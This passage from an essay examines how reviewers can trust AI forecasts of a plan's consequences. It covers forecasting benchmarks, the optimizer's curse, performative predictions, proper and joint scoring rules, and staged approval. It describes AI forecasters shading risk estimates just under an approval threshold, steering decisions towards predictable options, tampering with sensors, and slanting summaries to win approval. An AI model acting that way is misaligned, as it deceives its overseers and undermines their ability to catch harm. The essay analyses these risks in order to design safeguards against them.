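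They also tested seven models' predictions separately. Overall accuracy was often fairly high because most actions were safe, but the models missed many of the risky ones. Several also did much worse when predicting more than one action ahead, and a reviewer would mostly need warnings about those later risks.

### Predicting events and predicting effects

AI systems have a much better record on questions about world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

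For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 50%, a 20-point deficit means the bots gave it about 41%, and a 0.26-point deficit means they gave it 49.9%. The professionals still did well individually, and four of the ten beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points, so a large ensemble of mostly weaker forecasters did worse than a small ensemble of good ones.

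Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows a bot in first place on 20 August, with AI systems in five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won before. The result of a single contest with many entrants is partly luck, but there is other evidence that AI systems forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So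 Fast*. It has not found that language models match superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledges that its sample is small.

Someone who can predict events well may still be unable to predict what a plan would change. Imagine 100 regions with weak finances and 100 with strong finances. A long shortage has a 10% chance in a weak region and a 2% chance in a strong one, however many suppliers the region uses. If 80 of the weak regions and 20 of the strong ones buy from a single supplier, the rates are:

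- single supplier: (80 × 10% + 20 × 2%)/100 = 8.4%
- several suppliers: (20 × 10% + 80 × 2%)/100 = 3.6%

In this example, switching to a single supplier has no effect. The gap of 4.8 points arises because poor regions tend both to choose one supplier and to run short. A forecaster who gives these two figures is still perfectly reliable, and the gap looks much like the one in the simulation.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes three kinds of question: whether an event will happen, whether it will happen if another event does, and whether that other event would cause it. He reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement.

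An AI could try to isolate the effect by comparing only regions that are alike in other ways. In the example, comparing weak regions with weak regions gives 10% for both, which is correct. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method fails if the list omits a characteristic that matters. At least one company does something like this, according to Alexander, but no studies show how well it works.

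Such forecasts are hard to check because a region either adopts the plan or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from the same point. They can then compare an AI's forecast for the changed game with what happens in it. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts became much worse when the researchers made a real change and told the model about it. When they gave it a dummy condition that changed nothing, its forecasts were about as good as before, so the wording of the question did not cause the decline. The test was small, and newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a larger benchmark of conditional forecasts.

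## What the weather record rests on that a plan review may lack

ECMWF's five-day probabilities are good partly because forecasters get new cases every day, the physics stays the same, and thermometers record what happened. An AI's plans differ from weather in each of these ways and several others.

| Condition | Daily weather forecasts | Reviews of large plans |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable cases | Thousands of stations every day | Few plans, all different |
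| Outcomes to score | Every forecast gets one | Rejected plans never get one |
| Laws | Physics, which does not change | People react to plans and forecasts |
| List of outcomes | Known in advance | May omit the harm that matters |
| Selection | Nobody chooses the weather | The planner picks the plan with the best forecast |
| Forecaster's interests | Little stake in rain or sun | The planner may gain from approval |
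| Observations | The forecast cannot alter them | The plan may change what the sensors show |

### Too few cases

An organisation might review 300 large plans, about one a week for six years, each with a stated 1% chance of serious harm. If the 1% is right, about three plans will cause serious harm. If the true chance is 3%, about nine will. Someone who calls the forecasts too optimistic after seven or more harmful plans would wrongly reject accurate forecasts about 3% of the time, and would miss the error about 20% of the time if the true chance is 3%.

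The 300 plans would also be of different kinds, and reviewers could learn little about a plan to rewrite a bank's software from a plan to change a hospital's suppliers. The organisation would probably replace its AI several times in six years. When ECMWF changes its model, it runs the new one on past weather. Reviewers could likewise ask a new AI to forecast the consequences of old plans, but the AI may have learned their outcomes in training.

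Short-range predictions give reviewers more to score. A plan might come with 20 of them, such as its cost by March or the number of late deliveries. Three hundred plans would then produce 6,000 outcomes, although outcomes from the same plan are not independent. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contain only 60% of the results, reviewers will know within months that the forecaster is overconfident. Good scores on these predictions are weaker evidence that a forecaster can predict rare disasters. ECMWF's AI ensemble, for example, predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones well but badly underestimates their strongest winds.

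### Rejected plans

If reviewers reject every plan with a stated risk above 5%, they never find out whether forecasts of 10% are reliable. A forecaster who is far too pessimistic about one kind of plan could block it for years without getting a bad score.

A forecaster can also exploit this gap. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster falsely predicts a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to Route B, where traffic is easy to predict, and so earns a good score. The lie goes undiscovered because no one uses Route A.

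They also give a numerical example, adapted from work by Othman and Sandholm. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25% of the time, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, because a yes-or-no event is hardest to predict when its chance is 50%. If the forecaster instead gives the better action only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse action, which halves the chance of success, but the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

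One known remedy is to approve some plans at random, including ones with poor forecasts, and give their forecast scores more weight. If reviewers let through one in 50 of the plans they would otherwise reject, the score for each of those counts 50 times. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this sometimes requires choosing actions that forecasters expect to be worse. That may be acceptable for a cheap plan that might waste some money, but nobody should carry out a plan with a 10% chance of catastrophe to test a forecast. The paper proposes forecasting a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the real consequences, so that the decision-maker can always choose the action with the best forecast. How well this can work is limited by how closely the proxy matches what people care about.

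### People react to plans and to forecasts

Climate projections can change the emissions they assume, and forecasts of a plan's consequences have the same problem on a shorter timescale. Boeken and colleagues give a simple example in which no correct forecast exists. If the stated chance of a Covid wave is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and prevents the wave. If the stated chance is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and the wave comes.

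When people act on a forecast, more than one forecast can be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. Under the example's formula, a published chance of 10%, 60% or 90% would be exactly right. Publishing 30% would lead to a true chance of about 25%, and an AI that kept revising its forecast to match would move down to 10%. If it started at 75%, the true chance would be 77%, and the same process would take the forecast up to 90%.

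The bank's customers would much prefer the 10% forecast, but an AI scored for accuracy with the Brier score would do best in this example by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true chance to about 95%. Its expected score would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest 10% (lower is better). Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecast influences its own outcome, the best-scoring forecast is generally not an honest one. In their simulations of a toy setting, errors greater than 5–10% were common.

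Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible response, as Boeken and colleagues say the IPCC's projections do. In the Covid example, a forecast of a wave without social distancing and no wave with it is correct whatever the government decides. This approach works only if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, the forecaster has to account for that too. Some Covid forecasters instead predicted only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect.

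Reviewers could check whether people react to published forecasts by keeping some forecasts secret until the outcome is known. If the secret forecasts prove reliable and the published ones do not, people are probably responding to what they read.

### Harms that no run contains

A weather ensemble may be wrong about how much rain will fall, but its designers knew that rain was possible. A plan can have consequences that nobody thought to include in the model. Suppose an AI proposes that a city treat its drinking water with a cheaper chemical, and the reviewers ask about bacteria, taste and supply problems. If the treated water would dissolve lead from old pipes, but the world model contains no pipes, none of its 1,000 runs will show the lead, even if the probabilities for bacteria, taste and supply problems are all correct.

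In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors. A hazard may be missing from the criteria for judging plans, or the criteria may include it while the model underestimates it. Better calibration can correct an underestimate but can't add a missing hazard. They also warn that a world model can discard safety-relevant details that didn't matter for the task it learned.

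Reviewers usually discover an omission only after the harm has happened, but they can count these omissions. If 4 of their last 40 approved plans had an important consequence that the summary had not mentioned, the next summary could include a line for "something important that is not on this list", with a chance of about 10%. The true rate could be from about 3% to 24%. The line does not indicate how bad the surprise would be, but it warns readers that the listed harms are not the only possible ones.

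### The optimizer's curse

When an AI planner picks the plan with the best forecast, that forecast becomes misleading, because the choice tends to favor plans whose forecasts are too optimistic. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because nobody can use them to choose the weather.

Suppose an AI estimates the value of ten equally good plans, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks the plan with the highest estimate, that plan will on average turn out about 1.5 worse than forecast, because the highest of ten such errors averages about 1.5. This happens even though the ten forecasts together are unbiased. Smith and Winkler analysed and named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

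| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An AI can compare thousands of plans, so the optimizer's curse may affect it more than a committee that considers three. The curse also affects forecasts of risk. If ten plans each add 4 points of risk, and each estimate has the standard error of 1.56 points from the paired hospital simulation, the safest-looking plan would seem to add only 1.6 points on average.

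Equally good plans are the worst case, because then the errors alone decide which plan wins. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives results for three plans with different true values. When the values are 1 apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the planner finds the best plan 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the overestimate is only 0.07, and the planner finds the best plan 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the first figure at 0.22 because of an error in the simulation.)

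The curse also favours poorly understood plans. An uncertain option can rank above a better-known one just because its estimate contains more error, as the blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you*. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19 coins, and the highest is 60. The tenth box is accurately labelled 50. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

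According to Wang and colleagues, AI planners can make the same mistake. A planner's search favours actions whose outcomes the world model predicts too optimistically, which is a particular danger when the training data contain few examples of those actions. They point out that forecasts can be well calibrated on average but not for the plans the search selects. The model's own uncertainty estimates may not help, since in some experiments they were unreliable enough to make the results worse. Much of this evidence comes from simulated control tasks, and the survey found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the real risk of the plans chosen from its predictions.

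To check for the curse, reviewers should score their forecasts for approved plans separately from their other forecasts. If approved plans regularly do worse than predicted, the curse is a likely cause, although ordinary optimism would produce the same pattern.

One correction is to move each estimate towards the average for plans of that kind:

revised estimate = m + (estimate − m) · A/(A + E),

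where m is the average true value of such plans, A is the variance of their true values, and E is the variance of the estimate's error. The ensemble Kalman filter uses the same kind of fraction. If similar plans save 2 million on average, and both standard deviations are 1 million, an estimated saving of 3.5 million becomes 2.75 million. A plan with a less certain estimate moves further towards the average, so the correction can change which plan comes first. Commenters on the LessWrong post objected that it is often unclear what average and variance to assume. Reviewers with few past plans would have to guess both.

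Reviewers can also request a new forecast of the chosen plan, using runs that were not used to choose it. New runs of the same model remove the effect of lucky draws, but they repeat the model's errors, and those errors may be why the planner chose the plan. A forecast from an unrelated model is a better check.

### Forecasters with a stake in the answer

Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, not about what anyone does with the forecast, according to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). That assumption fails if an AI forecasts the consequences of its own plan and its training has rewarded it for getting plans approved.

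A proper scoring rule gives little protection in that case. Suppose the AI estimates that a plan has an 8% chance of causing harm, and the reviewers approve anything below 5%. Stating 4.9% instead of 8% worsens the expected Brier score by (0.08 − 0.049)², or about 0.001. If approval is worth more than that to the AI, it gains by lying. Many forecasts just under 5% and very few just over it would be a warning sign.

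Giving the forecast to a separate AI removes this motive. But the Route A example shows that a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can still gain by steering people towards whatever is easiest to predict. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering reviewers towards a predictable plan, because that makes the task equally easy for all the forecasters.

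In the earlier example, one forecaster might falsely give the better action a 20% chance while a competitor honestly gives it 50%. A decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each action will choose the better one. The dishonest forecaster then has an expected Brier score of 0.34, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. Hudson proves that with this rule, the decision-maker takes the best action whenever no forecaster could do better by changing only its own report. In a toy experiment, training on the competitive score could also remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

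Hudson shows that a decision-maker with two forecasters can use the average of their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, under fairly mild assumptions about what the decision-maker wants. Believing the more favourable forecast seems reckless when a plan might be dangerous, since the penalty for a false reassurance comes only after the harm. A more serious limitation is that the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two AIs trained on similar data could share a false belief, and neither would know that correcting it would win the competition. The competition also does not deter an AI that cares more about getting the plan approved than about its score.

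### When the sensors miss the harm

A forecast can match every instrument reading and still be wrong about what matters. In the drinking-water example, sensors at the treatment plant measure the water before it reaches the old pipes. A model trained to predict those readings could be right every day while lead builds up in people's homes.

A planner might even seek out such cases. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted futures look good. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. The prediction that the cameras will show a diamond comes true whether the diamond stays there or someone swaps it for a fake, so scoring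 the prediction against the footage gives the same result in both cases.

The AI may well represent the theft internally, because it has to model the world to predict what the cameras will show. Getting it to report that knowledge is the hard part. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, agree that using such a predictor directly for planning would probably require access to this hidden knowledge, though they think it could be useful for other purposes without it. Researchers were still debating the problem in papers such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

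Adding more sensors can help correct for manipulation in some cases. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies one in which several models estimate the soil's carbon content at a site that someone may have manipulated. The models must differ in how strongly the manipulation affects them, and everyone must know by how much. Suppose one model picks up the full effect and another picks up half of it, and they report 30 and 25 grams per kilogram. Ignoring noise, the manipulation added 10 to the first reading and 5 to the second, so the true value is 20. If someone can also alter the individual reports, each altered report adds another unknown, and the paper's guarantee no longer applies.

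A capable AI might find ways around extra sensors as well. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, ARC considers proposals that rely on other sensors or experiments to expose tampering, and gives cases in which it thinks they would fail. Unannounced checks by people would still catch many problems in the plans of today's AI systems. In the city, for example, inspectors could test water from randomly chosen kitchen taps.

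### Who decides what goes into the summary

Reviews of this kind may be pointless, according to an argument in *The Friendly AI Game*, a 2011 discussion on LessWrong. A participant called Alexandros had proposed an AI that submits every plan to a simulated copy of its designer for approval. Another participant imagined an AI that plans ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless, but catastrophic in some combination. No person could review them all, so the AI would have to pick out the consequences that matter morally. An AI that can do this, the participant concluded, "is one that doesn't need the oversight". Alexandros admitted to having no valid response.

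A third participant, ArisKatsaris, replied that knowing what people care about is different from knowing how much they care. A mechanic knows a customer will care about a $200 repair bill, but not whether the customer would rather keep the money or have a working car. A waitress who doesn't know whether peanuts matter to a customer can mention them. Similarly, an AI could list anything that might matter and let people decide.

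The reply is right about plans with few consequences, but it does not solve the problem of ten thousand changes. Those changes form about 50 million pairs, and the dangerous combination might involve more than two changes. The original argument also assumes, wrongly, that an AI that understands what matters to people will act to protect it. A swindler understands well what the victim cares about. An AI that behaved like a swindler would need oversight more than any other, and it could easily use the summary to mislead people.

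An ensemble can leave less to the AI's judgment. Reviewers can choose the outcomes themselves, such as deaths or a loss of drinking water, and count the runs in which these happen instead of inspecting each change. Any harmful combination of changes will then show up in the count, provided the world model represents how they interact. Reviewers can also read a few complete runs picked at random and ask a second AI to search the others for harms that the summary leaves out.

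They also need to understand what they read. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer knows the system well enough to detect its failures. A person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made adds only "a veneer of human oversight". Their example is software. Even the developers of a complex program often do not know what a change to its code will do.

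### Second opinions and approval in stages

A separate forecaster with no part in the plan is probably the easiest safeguard to add. It has no incentive to favor the plan, and its errors did not affect which plan the AI chose. It is less useful if it resembles the planner, and Wang and colleagues warn that models with shared data can fail in the same way. As with climate models, adding more forecasters of the same kind would help little. Disagreement between forecasters can still reveal a problem. If one gives a 2% chance of harm and another gives 20%, reviewers will learn more by finding out why than by averaging the two to 11%.

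Approval in stages gives reviewers evidence about the plan itself. The city could use the new chemical in one district for three months and test the taps before deciding about the rest. Suppose the reviewers consider two world models equally credible. In one, the water hardly affects the pipes, and the tests have a 10% chance of finding too much lead within three months. In the other, the water corrodes the pipes, and the chance is 60%. If the tests find too much lead, the probability that the corrosion model is right rises from 50% to 86%. If they don't, it falls to 31%. The reviewers can then forecast the next stage with the updated weights.

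Each stage also produces short-range predictions that can be scored. These scores are more relevant than results from other plans because they come from the plan under review. Reactions that were uncertain at the start, such as whether residents complain or suppliers raise their prices, become known before the next decision.

A trial cannot reveal harms that take longer than the trial to appear, or that appear only when everyone takes part. A three-month trial, for example, may be too short for corrosion to show. Small risks can also add up unnoticed. If a plan has 20 stages and each has an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance of serious harm in at least one stage is about 18%. Reviewers who look only at the next stage might approve all 20, so every new forecast should cover all the remaining stages.

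Stopping also has to remain possible. Wang and colleagues point out that a monitor can raise a correct alarm too late for the backup to work. Before each stage, reviewers should therefore decide which measurement would make them stop, and check that they could still undo the damage by the time they saw that measurement.

Some plans will have no useful record, and any probability of a rare harm would be mostly guesswork. Reviewers can then use storylines, as climate scientists do, and ask whether the city could cope if lead appeared in the tap water in the third year. If monthly tests would find the lead early and returning to the old treatment would quickly fix the problem, reviewers may not need to know how likely it is. If the harm would be severe and permanent, they have to judge its likelihood anyway, however roughly, or refuse the plan. People other than the planner should choose the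 scenarios, because a planner that wants approval could leave out the one that would get the plan rejected.
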